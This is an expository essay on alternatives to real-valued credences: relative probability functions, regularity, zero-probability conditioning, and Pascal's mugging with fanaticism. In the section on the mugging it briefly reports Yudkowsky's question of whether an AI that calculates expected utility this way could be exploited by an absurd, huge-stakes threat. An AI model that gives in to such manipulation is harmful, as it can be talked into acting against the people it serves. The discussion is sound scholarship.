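# Relative probability functions and other alternatives to real-valued credences for very unlikely events

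## Credences, expected value and two problems with very small probabilities

A relative probability function takes two events and gives the probability of the first relative to the second. Its value can be a positive number, such as 2 if rain tomorrow is twice as likely as snow, or it can be zero, infinity or "undefined". These functions are one of several alternatives to the standard way of measuring uncertainty, which gives each event a single real number from 0 to 1. Other alternatives start from conditional probabilities, rank several probability distributions by priority, allow probabilities above zero but smaller than every positive fraction, or replace numbers with judgements about which event is more likely. Philosophers, mathematicians and economists use them mostly for events so unlikely that the standard numbers seem to work badly.

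Real-valued credences raise two problems for very unlikely events. When two events both have probability exactly 0, we cannot compare their probabilities by division, because 0/0 is undefined. When a probability is tiny but positive, division works, but a large enough payoff can make that probability determine a decision. Discussions of very unlikely events often conflate these problems. Stating them requires a few standard definitions.

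### Credence, probability and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident in a possibility has a credence of 0.8 in it. A real-valued credence is an ordinary number between 0 and 1, such as 0.8.

The usual rules for probabilities come from the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who published them in 1933. No probability is negative. The probability that some possible outcome or other occurs is 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities, so a fair die lands on 1 or 2 with probability 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. Kolmogorov also applied this addition rule to infinite sequences of such events.

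A common argument that credences ought to obey these rules uses bets. Someone with credence 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and for a ticket that pays $1 if it lands tails. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1 however the coin lands. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

Conditional probability is the probability of one event given another. The standard treatment defines it as a ratio:

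P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) > 0.

The probability that a die landed on 1, given that it landed on an odd number, is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, an agent who learns B replaces her old credence in A with the same kind of ratio, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Credences guide choices through expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is, and an option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. According to the standard theory of rational choice, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson give the example of a coin bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails, offered to someone who values each dollar equally. Taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5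 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and declining has an expected utility of 0, so she should take it.

### Comparing events of probability zero

Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the ratio formula's requirement that P(B) be positive is a serious limitation, because some conditional probabilities seem to have clear values even when P(B) is 0. Suppose an infinitely fine dart is thrown at random at the line from 0 to 1, so that the probability of it landing in a given stretch equals the length of the stretch. A single point has no length, so each point has probability 0, although the dart is bound to hit one of them. If the dart landed on either 1/4 or 3/4, the probability that it landed on 1/4 is surely one half, but the formula yields only 0/0. Hájek takes a similar case from Émile Borel. If a point picked at random on the Earth's surface lies on the equator,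 the chance that it lies in the western hemisphere also seems to be one half, but the formula again yields 0/0 because the equator has no area.

The ratio 0/0 is undefined because any number times 0 is 0, which makes every number an equally good candidate for its value. This is most troubling when the two events do not seem equally likely. Sklar (2022), in *Relative Probability on Finite Outcome Spaces*, considers a distribution on the same line whose density at each point x is 2x. The density is 1 at the point 1/2 and 1/2 at the point 1/4, so people naturally regard the first point as twice as likely as the second. The probabilities of short intervals around the points support this view. A short interval of width w centred on x has probability 2xw, which is w around 1/2 and w/2 around 1/4. The ratio is exactly 2 however small the width, but at width zero both probabilities are 0 and their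 ratio is undefined.

Hájek points out that if we define the missing value as the limit of such ratios, the answer depends on how we approach the limit. Strips of even width that shrink onto the equator give one half for the western hemisphere, but strips that are wider in the west than in the east shrink onto the same equator and give more than one half. Kolmogorov knew about the problem and worked out a more elaborate account, in which one conditions on the result of a whole experiment rather than on a single event in isolation. It recovers the answer of one half but requires much more mathematics than a ratio.

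None of this needs an infinite space. Sklar gives an example with just three outcomes, where ε is a small positive number:

P(a) = 1 − ε, P(b) = 2ε/3, P(c) = ε/3.

Outcome b is twice as likely as c for every positive ε, but as ε goes to 0, the limiting distribution has P(a) = 1 and P(b) = P(c) = 0, so the factor of two is lost. Hájek gives a finite example of his own, in which an agent learns that a die landed on an odd number and, by conditionalization, drops her credence in "even" to 0. The probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, should be 1, but the ratio formula leaves it undefined.

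Some philosophers would do without these values. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, concludes that probabilities conditional on propositions of probability 0 are, for the most part, more trouble than they are worth. The lopsided strips around the equator give this view some support, because the "obvious" answer there depends on how we choose to approach the line. The die example is harder to dismiss, because it involves no limit and hardly anyone would dispute the missing value.

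### Regularity

A more direct remedy would be to require that only impossible events get probability 0, a condition called regularity. If an agent's credences satisfied it, she could compare any two possible events by dividing their probabilities, without ever getting 0/0.

Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, collects four arguments for regularity. The first is that an agent could presumably learn any proposition that is possible for her, but if its prior probability is 0, the ratio formula leaves all her new credences undefined. The second is that if P(A) = 0, then P(A and B) is also 0, so by the same formula no evidence B of positive probability can ever raise her credence in A. The third is that someone with credence 0 in A should regard $0 as a fair price at which to sell a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, but selling it exposes her to a possible loss with no possible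 gain. The fourth is that a credence of 0 in a proposition seems to mean being certain that it is false, and nobody should be certain that the dart will miss a given point.

Easwaran accepts none of these arguments. The arguments from learning and stubbornness assume that conditional probability has to be a ratio of unconditional probabilities. If an agent's conditional credences are not defined from her unconditional ones, she can learn a proposition of probability 0, and learning it can raise her credence in another such proposition from 0 to a high value. Against the betting argument, Easwaran observes that selling the ticket at $0 has an expected gain of exactly zero, the same as not selling it, and the agent may break this tie by noticing that she could lose money by selling but could not gain any. Similarly, he replies to the last argument that a representation of someone's beliefs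 includes the set of possibilities she has not ruled out as well as her credences. The point 1/4 is in that set and a contradiction is not, which distinguishes them even though both have probability 0.

Whether or not regularity is a good requirement, real-valued credences cannot satisfy it on uncountable spaces, which have too many members to arrange even in an infinite list. The points on a line form such a space. Hájek's proof starts with an uncountable collection of events, no two of which can happen together.

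- At most one of them can have probability 1, at most two can have probability 1/2 or more, and in general at most n can have probability 1/n or more. Any more than that, and the total would exceed 1.
- Every positive real number, however small, is at least 1/n for some whole number n. So every event with positive probability turns up in one of these finite groups.
- Finite groups, taken one after another, make a list. The events with positive probability therefore fit on a list, and uncountably many events remain off it. Those have probability 0 or no probability at all.

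The argument doesn't assume that the events are equally likely, so it also applies to skewed distributions. When the members of a space can be put in a list, regularity is easy to satisfy by giving them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Anyone who wants regularity for the dart has to give up real-valued credences, which is one of the main motives for the alternatives.

### Tiny probabilities and very large payoffs

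The other problem arises even when no event has probability zero. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by payoffs, so a large enough payoff can make up for almost any improbability. Blaise Pascal relied on this in the seventeenth century when he argued for wagering on God. If salvation has infinite utility, any positive probability of it gives wagering infinite expected utility, which beats every finite alternative. Infinite utilities cause other difficulties too, so one might hope that they are the source of this problem.

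Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, uses only finite payoffs. In his dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun tries to talk Pascal out of his wallet, which holds 10 livres, by promising to return the next day with ten times the amount. Pascal puts the chance of that at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the amount. Pascal sensibly answers that he is much less likely to see 20,000 livres than 100, and his credence drops as the promise grows.

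The mugger then changes his approach. He says that he has magical powers and can provide any finite amount of utility, and he asks for Pascal's credence *before* he names an amount. Pascal gives a credence of one in a quadrillion that the mugger has these powers, and one in 10 quadrillion that he has them and will also keep whatever promise he makes, however extravagant. The mugger can then promise enough utility to offset that low credence.

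Pascal has also agreed that he measures utility in happy days of life, that 2,000 such days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and that there is no upper limit. He neither dislikes risk as such nor discounts the future. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. A quadrillion is 10^15, so his credence is 10^−16. A promise of 10 quadrillion (10^16) extra days would bring an expected gain of exactly one day, which matches the value of the wallet and makes the deal fair. Feeling generous, the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10^18):

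(10^−16 × 10^18) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

A lower credence would not have helped Pascal much. If the wallet is worth c to him and his credence that the mugger will keep the promise is p, handing it over has positive expected value whenever the promise is worth more than c/p. If he had said one in 10^30, the mugger would have needed to promise a little over 10^30 days, which is just as easy to say. Pascal can avoid this only if his credence shrinks at least as fast as the promise grows. It did when they were talking about livres, but he then stated a single credence for promises of every size.

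The original case and the name come from Yudkowsky (2007), *Pascal's Mugging*, in which the stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless his victim hands over five dollars. The arrows are a notation for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it; the number in the threat is far larger again. Yudkowsky chose such a number because some formal versions of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, set the prior probability of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that specifies it, and a short program can specify a gigantic number. With such a prior, the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks, so a reasoner cannot count on Pascal's sensible answer about the livres. Yudkowsky asked whether someone could exploit an AI that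 calculated this way, since it would have no instinct to dismiss the threat as absurd, and said that he had no satisfactory resolution.

The problem arises even without a mugger. Hájek and Jackson observe that there is some probability that a random person in the street would repay the gift of a wallet as lavishly as the mugger promises to, though that person has promised nothing. If the probability is positive and the imagined reward is large enough, one should offer the wallet unasked, and the same applies to the next passer-by.

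Philosophers call the general view behind these verdicts fanaticism. As Wilkinson (2022) defines it in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, for any probability ε above 0 and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough that a gamble with probability ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for sure. Hájek and Jackson give an example in which one donation is certain to save 1,000 people and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing some larger amount of good. Under fanaticism, some finite amount of good is large enough to make the second donation better. For someone who maximizes the expected number of lives saved, saving more than 10 million people would be enough.

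That last step depends on how value is counted. Wilkinson distinguishes expected value, in which ten times as many lives always count for ten times as much, from expected utility, in which utility can be any increasing function of value and may level off below some ceiling. Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit, because V can always be made larger than v/ε. Maximizing expected utility does so only if utility is unbounded too, and Bostrom's Pascal says that his is. Many philosophers treat a fanatical conclusion as proof that the reasoning is flawed, but Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it.

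Pascal's problem differs from that of comparing two points on a line, where the ratio of the probabilities is 0/0. His credence that the mugger will deliver is 10^−16, and his credence that the mugger will not is 1 − 10^−16. The ratio of the first to the second is well defined and slightly more than 10^−16. A system for comparing events of probability 0 could therefore succeed completely at that task without changing Pascal's decision to hand over his wallet.

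If Pascal gave the mugger's promise a credence of exactly 0, its expected value would be 0 × 10^18 = 0, and he could keep his wallet. But if he updated by the ratio formula, his credence would stay at 0 even after he saw the mugger fill the alley with gold, provided he had given that sight a positive probability beforehand. The alternatives to real-valued credences let him draw finer distinctions among events with probabilities at or near zero. Whether they give him any reason to place the promise among those events, rather than at his own estimate of one in 10 quadrillion, is a separate question.

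## How a relative probability function works

The usual theory assigns each event a number and compares events by dividing those numbers. Sklar instead starts with a function P(x, y) that gives the probability of one outcome relative to another, and he recovers ordinary probabilities from it where he can. In *Episode 263* of his podcast, The Local Maximum, he describes this as a question of how to organize probability theory, and he does not claim that Kolmogorov's axioms are false. People often know a ratio without knowing the numbers behind it. Someone who thinks rain is twice as likely as snow, and snow three times as likely as hail, can work out that rain is six times as likely as hail, whatever the three probabilities are. Sklar suggests that a forecaster who struggles to put a number on one election may find it easier to compare it with a related one.

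Others had made comparisons of this kind before him. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi took conditional probabilities as basic in the 1950s. In *Independence on relative probability spaces and consistent assessments in game trees* (1997), Kohlberg and Reny analysed games by comparing events of probability zero.

### Values, including "undefined"

Sklar works with a finite outcome space, which is a finite list of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. For any two outcomes x and y on the list, P(x, y) takes one of these values:

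- a positive number, if x is that many times as likely as y
- 0, if x is infinitely less likely than y
- ∞, if x is infinitely more likely than y
- *, read "undefined", if the function leaves the comparison open.

A value of 0 means that x is so unlikely compared with y that no positive number can express the ratio, but x may still be possible.

Chaining comparisons requires multiplication, as when 2 × 3 gave 6 above. Most products work as one would expect: 0 times a finite number is 0, and ∞ times a positive number is ∞. Sklar adds two rules:

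0 · ∞ = *, and * · m = * for every value m.

The dart from the previous section shows why 0 · ∞ has to be undefined. Suppose the density at each point x is 2x, and the dart can hit the point 1/4, the point 1/2, or neither. The probability of hitting 1/4 relative to hitting neither is 0, and the probability of hitting neither relative to hitting 1/2 is ∞. Multiplying these to compare 1/4 with 1/2 gives 0 · ∞. The correct ratio is 1/2, but with another density it could be 3 or 1/10 and the product would still be 0 · ∞, so no single value for the product would be right in every case.

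The other rule holds even when m is 0. Although 0 times any number is 0, * · 0 is still * because the undefined comparison could have had the value ∞, and ∞ · 0 is undefined.

These rules conflict with the natural requirement that comparing x with z directly should give exactly the same value as comparing them through y. In the dart example, the direct comparison of 1/4 with 1/2 has the value 1/2, but the comparison through "neither" has the value *. Sklar could restore equality only by making the direct comparison undefined too, which would discard the ratio the theory was meant to keep.

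He therefore replaces equality with a one-way relation called matching. A value m matches a value n if m equals n, or if n is *. So 1/2, 7, 0, ∞ and * all match *, but * does not match 1/2. When the indirect route gives a definite answer, the direct comparison must equal it, and when the indirect route gives *, the direct comparison can have any value.

Streufert (2006), in *Characterizing Consistency by Monomials and by Product Dispersions*, had used nearly the same device, a table called a "dispersion" that lists a relative probability from 0 to ∞ for every pair of elements in a finite set. Where Sklar writes 0 · ∞ = *, Streufert lets the product be the whole range from 0 to ∞ and requires only that the direct comparison fall within it. Unlike dispersions, Sklar's functions can leave some comparisons blank.

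### The three axioms

A relative probability function, in Sklar's sense, is any function with these values that satisfies three axioms for all outcomes x, y and z.

- Identity: P(x, x) = 1.
- Inverse: P(x, y) = 1/P(y, x), where 1/0 is ∞, 1/∞ is 0 and 1/* is *.
- Composition: P(x, z) matches P(x, y) · P(y, z).

The identity axiom makes every outcome exactly as likely as itself, however unlikely it is. The ratio formula cannot give this result for an outcome of probability 0. The inverse axiom already requires P(x, x) to equal its own reciprocal, which leaves only 1 and * (undefined), and the identity axiom rules out *.

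Under the inverse axiom, if rain is twice as likely as snow, snow must be half as likely as rain. Two outcomes therefore can't each be infinitely less likely than the other, and a function that compares rain with snow must also compare snow with rain.

Composition is the main constraint. Suppose the ratio of A to B is 2 and the ratio of B to C is 3. Their product is 6, so A must be six times as likely as C. A function that makes A five times as likely as C is excluded, as is one that leaves A and C uncompared, since * does not match 6. Composition also excludes cycles. If A is infinitely less likely than B, and B is infinitely less likely than C, then the product is 0 · 0 = 0, so A must be infinitely less likely than C and cannot be more likely than it.

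The axioms only require comparisons to be consistent with one another. They don't require a dart to be as likely to hit one point as another, or a stranger to be less likely to keep his promise the more he promises. A function built from foolish comparisons can therefore satisfy all three axioms. Kolmogorov's axioms are similarly permissive, since they allow a coin to have any bias.

### Comparable outcomes, possibility classes and anchors

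Two outcomes are comparable if their relative probability is anything other than *. Comparability is not transitive. Suppose a is infinitely more likely than both b and c, and the probability of b relative to c is *. Then b and c are each comparable with a, but not with each other. This satisfies the axioms because multiplying the probability of b relative to a by the probability of a relative to c gives 0 · ∞ = *, which matches the * assigned to b relative to c.

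If the ratio of A to B and the ratio of B to C are both positive and finite, so is the ratio of A to C, because it is their product. The outcomes therefore fall into groups, called possibility classes, within which every ratio is positive and finite. Every outcome belongs to exactly one class, though it may be the only member. Outcomes in the same class also compare in the same way with any outcome outside it. If one member is infinitely less likely than the outside outcome, all the members are, and if one member is incomparable with it, so are the rest.

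When every pair of outcomes is comparable, the classes form a single ranking from most to least likely. *Products of Representations Characterize the Products of Dispersions*, a paper on Streufert's version of the theory, describes the classes as separated by infinite relative probability. The function then amounts to a ranked list of classes with an ordinary probability distribution inside each.

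An anchor is an outcome relative to which every outcome has a finite value, possibly 0, so no outcome is infinitely more likely than an anchor or incomparable with it. If every pair of outcomes in a finite space is comparable, an anchor exists. We can find one by starting with any outcome and, as long as some other outcome is infinitely more likely than the current one, we keep moving to such an outcome. Composition rules out returning to an outcome already visited, so the search must end, and the last outcome it reaches is an anchor.

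Without full comparability, there may be no anchor. Suppose a burglary has four suspects, exactly one of whom is guilty. A detective thinks the cook is twice as likely to be guilty as the gardener, and that two strangers seen nearby are equally likely to be guilty, but she has no opinion on how the staff compare with the strangers. The staff form one possibility class and the strangers another, and every comparison between the two classes is *. No suspect is an anchor, because each is incomparable with two of the others.

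In the extreme case, a relative probability function compares none of its outcomes with each other. Sklar defines this function as assigning * to every pair, which must mean every pair of different outcomes, because the identity axiom makes each outcome as likely as itself.

### Getting back to ordinary probabilities

Suppose that all the ratios in a space are positive and finite, so that there is just one possibility class. Sklar proves, as his Theorem 5.7, that such a function is equivalent to an ordinary probability distribution in which every outcome has positive probability. To convert it, pick any outcome r, add up the probabilities of all the outcomes relative to r, and divide each by the total:

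p(x) = P(x, r) / [sum of P(y, r) over all outcomes y].

If rain, snow and hail are the only possible outcomes, with the ratios given earlier, and r is hail, their relative probabilities are 6, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives the ordinary probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If r is snow, the relative probabilities are 2, 1 and 1/3, and dividing by their sum, 10/3, gives the same result. The choice of r never matters, because changing it multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Dividing one outcome's ordinary probability by another's gives their relative probability.

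So for outcomes with positive probabilities, relative probability is a change of notation. It may be convenient, because many statistical calculations need only the ratios, but it cannot express any belief that real-valued credences cannot. Sklar does not discuss Pascal's mugging, but his theorem can be applied to it. Bostrom's Pascal gives positive probabilities both to the mugger keeping his promise and to his breaking it, so there is one possibility class. Converting Pascal's credences to ratios and back therefore returns the same credences that led him to hand over his wallet.

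The conversion also works with several classes, provided r is an anchor. Outcomes in the anchor's class get positive probabilities that add up to 1, and all the others get 0. Streufert does the same with dispersions and notes that each dispersion yields exactly one ordinary distribution. But many functions yield the same distribution, because the conversion erases every comparison among the outcomes that get 0.

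Without an anchor, the comparisons do not determine a single distribution. In the burglary, let t be the probability that a member of staff did it. The probability that the cook did it is then 2t/3, the gardener t/3, and each stranger (1 − t)/2. These numbers fit everything the detective believes whether t is 0.1 or 0.9. She could set t to one half on the grounds that she has no reason to favour either group, but that would be a new judgement that her comparisons do not imply.

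### What survives in the limit

The advantage over ordinary probability appears when some outcomes become infinitely unlikely. In Sklar's three-outcome example,

P(a) = 1 − ε, P(b) = 2ε/3, P(c) = ε/3.

As ε goes to 0, the ordinary probabilities approach 1, 0 and 0, and the factor of two between b and c is lost.

We can take the same limit with the ratios. The probability of b relative to a is (2ε/3)/(1 − ε), and the probability of c relative to a is (ε/3)/(1 − ε). Both go to 0. But the probability of b relative to c is (2ε/3)/(ε/3) = 2 for every positive ε, so its limit is also 2. The table below shows the limiting function. Each entry is the probability of the outcome on the left relative to the outcome at the top.

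| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| b | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

This table satisfies all three axioms. Comparing b with c through a gives 0 · ∞ = *, which the table's value of 2 matches. There are two possibility classes, {a} and {b, c}, and a is the only anchor. Converting the table to an ordinary distribution gives a, b and c probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, the same limit as before.

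Economists needed a way to keep such ratios because the best strategy in a game often gives some moves probability 0, and players still need beliefs about what happened if someone makes one. In one of Streufert's examples, the first player can choose L, D or R and chooses R for certain. If she chooses L, another player chooses between ℓ and d, and would choose ℓ for certain. A third player gets to move only after D, or after L followed by d, and cannot tell which occurred. Both have probability 0, so he cannot use the ratio formula to calculate how likely each is, given that he gets to move. But in Streufert's table, L is half as likely as D, and d is infinitely less likely than ℓ. L followed by d is therefore infinitely less likely than D, and the third player should be sure that the first player chose D.

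Sklar proves two general results about limits. For functions on a finite space in which every pair of outcomes is comparable, they come to this:

- Closure: if a sequence of relative probability functions converges, meaning that each of its ratios approaches some value from 0 to ∞, then the limit is itself a relative probability function.
- Compactness: every sequence of such functions, even one that does not converge, contains a subsequence that does.

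A relative probability function on three outcomes can be treated as a point in six-dimensional space, with one coordinate for the ratio of each ordered pair of different outcomes. Some ratios are infinite, but we can replace each ratio m of x to y with m/(1 + m), which is the probability of x given that either x or y happens and always lies between 0 and 1. Every function is then a point in a six-dimensional cube, and any sequence of points in the cube has a convergent subsequence. The limit is also a relative probability function if the axioms still hold there. Identity and inverse clearly do. Composition holds wherever multiplication is continuous, and multiplication fails to be continuous only at 0 · ∞, where the matching relation imposes no constraint.

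The set of ordinary distributions on a finite space is also closed and compact, so ordinary limits exist too, but sequences with different relative probabilities can have the same ordinary limit. If P(b) = ε/3 and P(c) = 2ε/3, the ordinary limit is again 1, 0 and 0, though c is now twice as likely as b. The limit is also the same if P(b) = ε² and P(c) = ε, though b becomes infinitely less likely than c. The three sequences all have different relative limits.

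A sequence of probability distributions doesn't always determine the relative probability of two outcomes in the limit. Suppose that b is twice as likely as c at the first step, half as likely at the next, and so on alternately, while both probabilities shrink towards 0. The ordinary distributions still converge to 1, 0 and 0, but the relative functions do not converge. Compactness guarantees a convergent subsequence, but we can pick one whose limit makes b twice as likely as c or one whose limit makes it half as likely. A relative probability function can represent either ratio, but the theory doesn't favour one over the other, so the choice has to be made on other grounds. Hájek's strips around the equator posed the same problem.

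### The shape of the space

The ordinary probability distributions on three outcomes can be drawn as a triangle. Each corner represents certainty in one outcome, the sides represent distributions in which one outcome has probability 0, and the interior represents those in which all three have positive probability. In Sklar's example, the distribution moves towards corner a as ε shrinks. The problem, as he explains on The Local Maximum, is that many relative probability functions share that corner, because b can have any probability relative to c when a has all the probability.

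He guessed that the right shape for three outcomes was a hexagon, but when he tried to draw it, some functions fell outside. He left the question open in the paper and said on the podcast that some mathematician probably had a great insight into it. Matúš had already answered it in *Conditional Probabilities and Permutahedron* (2003), which proved that the conditional probabilities on a finite space correspond one to one with the points of a permutahedron, a shape whose corners stand for the possible orderings of a list. *Relations among conditional probabilities* (2008) restates the theorem. The permutahedron is a hexagon for three outcomes and a solid with 24 corners for four. The result also applies to relative probability functions in which every pair is comparable, since these contain the same information as a full set of conditional probabilities.

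For three outcomes, we can draw the hexagon by giving each outcome a score. We pair the outcome with each of the other two, find its probability given that one of the pair happens, and add the two probabilities. In the limit of Sklar's example, a has probability 1 in both of its pairs, so it scores 2. Outcome b has probability 0 when paired with a and 2/3 when paired with c, so it scores 2/3. Outcome c has probabilities 0 and 1/3, so it scores 1/3. The three scores always add up to 3, so if we plot them as coordinates, all the points lie on a plane. Together they fill a hexagon whose corners are the six arrangements of 2, 1 and 0.

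The six corners are the functions that put each outcome in a class of its own. Three of the edges correspond to the sides of the old triangle. Each of the other three replaces a corner of the triangle and has a point for every possible ratio between the two outcomes whose ordinary probability is zero there. The limit of Sklar's example is on one of these, a third of the way along the edge where a scores 2. The interior is still the set of ordinary distributions with three positive probabilities, so everything that relative probability adds for three outcomes is on the boundary. Functions with undefined comparisons are not in the hexagon, because an outcome with an undefined comparison has no definite score.

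### From outcomes to events

So far the function has compared single outcomes. An event, such as a die landing on an even number, is a set of outcomes, and comparing two events means adding up the outcomes in each. Choose an outcome r from the two events such that nothing in either event is infinitely more likely than r. Then

P(A, B) = [sum of P(x, r) over x in A] / [sum of P(y, r) over y in B].

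The choice of r ensures that every term is finite and that at least one of the two sums is positive, so the result is never 0/0. It can be a positive number or 0, or it can be ∞ if the bottom sum is 0.

In the limit of Sklar's example, let A be {b} and B be {b, c}, with b as r. The top sum is P(b, b) = 1 and the bottom sum is P(b, b) + P(c, b) = 1 + 1/2, so {b} has probability 1/(3/2) = 2/3 relative to {b, c}, even though both events have ordinary probability 0. The outcome r has to come from the events themselves, because using a, which belongs to neither, would make both sums 0.

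This calculation also gives a conditional probability, because the probability of A given B is the probability of "A and B" relative to B. The probability of b, given that either b or c happened, is therefore 2/3. This relation lets an agent update by Bayes' rule using only ratios. An ordinary unconditional probability is the probability of an event relative to the whole outcome space. On the podcast, Sklar illustrates this informally by comparing a coin landing heads with the sun coming up tomorrow, which is close enough to certain to serve as a standard.

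The familiar addition rule survives. If A and B cannot both happen, the probability of "A or B" relative to any non-empty event C is P(A, C) + P(B, C). But addition has an odd consequence when the outcomes belong to different classes. Compare {a, b} with {a}, taking a as r:

P({a, b}, {a}) = (1 + 0)/1 = 1.

The events {a} and {a, b} are equally likely, although {a, b} includes a further outcome that could happen. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a happens and another pays $1 if either a or b happens. The second ticket never pays less and might pay more, but the function makes the two payouts equally likely. A supporter of regularity would object, since one standard argument for regularity concerns a bet that can lose but cannot win. An agent can still find a reason to prefer the second ticket by setting aside a, which the events share, and comparing what remains, which is {b} for the second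 ticket and the empty set for the first. An agent who compares only the whole events will miss this difference.

The "nothing" in that comparison is the empty event, which contains no outcomes and so cannot happen. A sum with no terms is 0, so the empty event has probability 0 relative to every other event, and every other event has probability ∞ relative to it. This correctly distinguishes the impossible from the infinitely unlikely. For example, {b} has probability 0 relative to {a}, but ∞ relative to the empty event. When we compare the empty event with itself, the formula gives 0/0, but the identity axiom requires 1, so a separate rule must set the value to 1. This rule does not conflict with the other axioms.

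Like Easwaran's reply to the last argument for regularity, this approach relies on a list of possibilities that the agent has not ruled out. Outcome b counts as more probable than the empty event only because someone included b in the outcome space.

### Events with incomparable outcomes

Event values require every pair of outcomes to be comparable. Sklar says on The Local Maximum that he tried to handle events containing incomparable outcomes but gave up without a conclusive result. For example, if b and c are incomparable, the probability of {b} relative to {b, c} would be 1/(1 + *), which could be any number from 0 to 1 depending on what we substitute for *.

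The restriction is sometimes stricter than necessary. Suppose that a is infinitely more likely than both b and c, which remain incomparable. The probability of {a, b} relative to {a, c} is then (1 + 0)/(1 + 0) = 1, whatever the relation between b and c. In the burglary, the detective can say that the cook has probability 2/3 relative to the two members of staff, since that comparison does not involve the strangers. A fuller theory might define an event's value whenever every way of assigning the missing relative probabilities gives the same result. As it stands, the symbol * can be fully used only in comparisons between single outcomes. This limits its use in decisions, which usually depend on events that include many outcomes.

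### Independent events and the size of the gaps

A relative probability function ranks its possibility classes but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Suppose one outcome has probability ε and another has probability ε². In the limit as ε goes to 0, both are infinitely less likely than a near-certain outcome. The function also ranks the second outcome below the first if they belong to the same space, but this difference is lost if they belong to separate spaces.

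This matters when we combine independent experiments. Suppose two independent machines are each infinitely less likely to jam than to work. With ordinary probabilities, we could compare "only the first jams" with "only the second jams" by multiplying. Here the multiplication gives 0 · ∞ = *, which leaves the comparison open. If each machine's chance of jamming shrinks like ε, the two events are equally likely in the limit. If the second machine's chance shrinks like ε² instead, the first machine is infinitely more likely to be the one that jams. The relative functions that describe the machines separately are the same in both cases. Streufert notes more generally that many different combined tables can share the same separate tables, which never happens with independent ordinary distributions.

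One remedy is to record the sizes of the gaps between classes, which Streufert does by giving each move in a game a coefficient and a power of n, a number that grows without limit. In the example with L, D and R, the moves get 1/n, 2/n and 1, and the unlikely reply d gets 6/n². The power determines a move's class and how far down that class is, and the coefficients give the ratios within a class. L followed by d comes to (1/n) × (6/n²) = 6/n³, which vanishes relative to the 2/n for D. *Products of Representations Characterize the Products of Dispersions* develops this idea and shows that the different ways of combining two tables correspond to different sizes of the gaps. Besides making comparisons within each experiment, an agent who adopts this remedy has to judge how quickly one infinitely unlikely thing vanishes compared with another, and it is hard to see what evidence could bear on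 that.

### Why the space has to be finite

All of this applies only to finite outcome spaces, and several of the steps above depend on that restriction. Sklar says on the podcast that ratios become stranger and more interesting in infinite spaces, but that the finite case already filled his thirty pages. Suppose there is an outcome for every whole number, and each is infinitely more likely than the one before. Every pair is comparable and all three axioms hold, but there is no anchor because a more likely outcome always follows. Without an anchor, the conversion to ordinary probabilities cannot start. Infinite lotteries, in which every ticket is equally likely, have anchors but raise a different problem because the relative probabilities of the tickets add up to infinity.

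For a dart with density 2x, we can set the probability of each positive point x relative to each other positive point y to x/y. This satisfies the axioms for every pair of points and makes 1/2 twice as likely as 1/4. But it does not determine how likely the dart is to land in the left half of the line. Each half contains infinitely many points, the relative probabilities in each half sum to infinity, and ∞/∞ is as uninformative as 0/0. To treat the dart within Sklar's theory, we have to name a few points and lump the rest of the line together, as the three-outcome version did at the start.

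## Updating relative probabilities on evidence

An agent with a relative probability function updates it by multiplying each ratio by a number that depends on the evidence. Take two hypotheses, h1 and h2, and a piece of evidence D. Statisticians call her probabilities before she learns D the prior, and her probabilities afterwards the posterior. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability of h1:

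P(h1 | D) = P(D | h1) · P(h1) / P(D).

The denominator takes the most work, because P(D) is a sum over every hypothesis of how probable D is on it, weighted by the prior. But the formula for h2 has the same denominator, so it cancels when we divide one formula by the other:

P(h1 | D) / P(h2 | D) = [P(D | h1) / P(D | h2)] · [P(h1) / P(h2)].

The factor in the first brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is on h1 divided by how probable it is on h2. The new ratio is therefore the old ratio times the likelihood ratio, and no sum is necessary. Sklar writes the rule as P(h1, h2 | D) = P_D(h1, h2) · P(h1, h2), where P_D is the likelihood ratio. (At one point he equates the likelihood ratio with P(D and h1)/P(D and h2), which is really the posterior ratio, but the rule itself is correct.)

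Yudkowsky gives an example in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Someone rolls a die out of sight, and a bell then has a 20% chance of ringing if the die landed on 1 and a 10% chance otherwise. The probability of a 1 relative to any other result starts at 1/5. The bell rings, which is twice as likely after a 1, so the ratio doubles to 2/5. The ordinary probability of a 1 is now 2/7, or about 29%.

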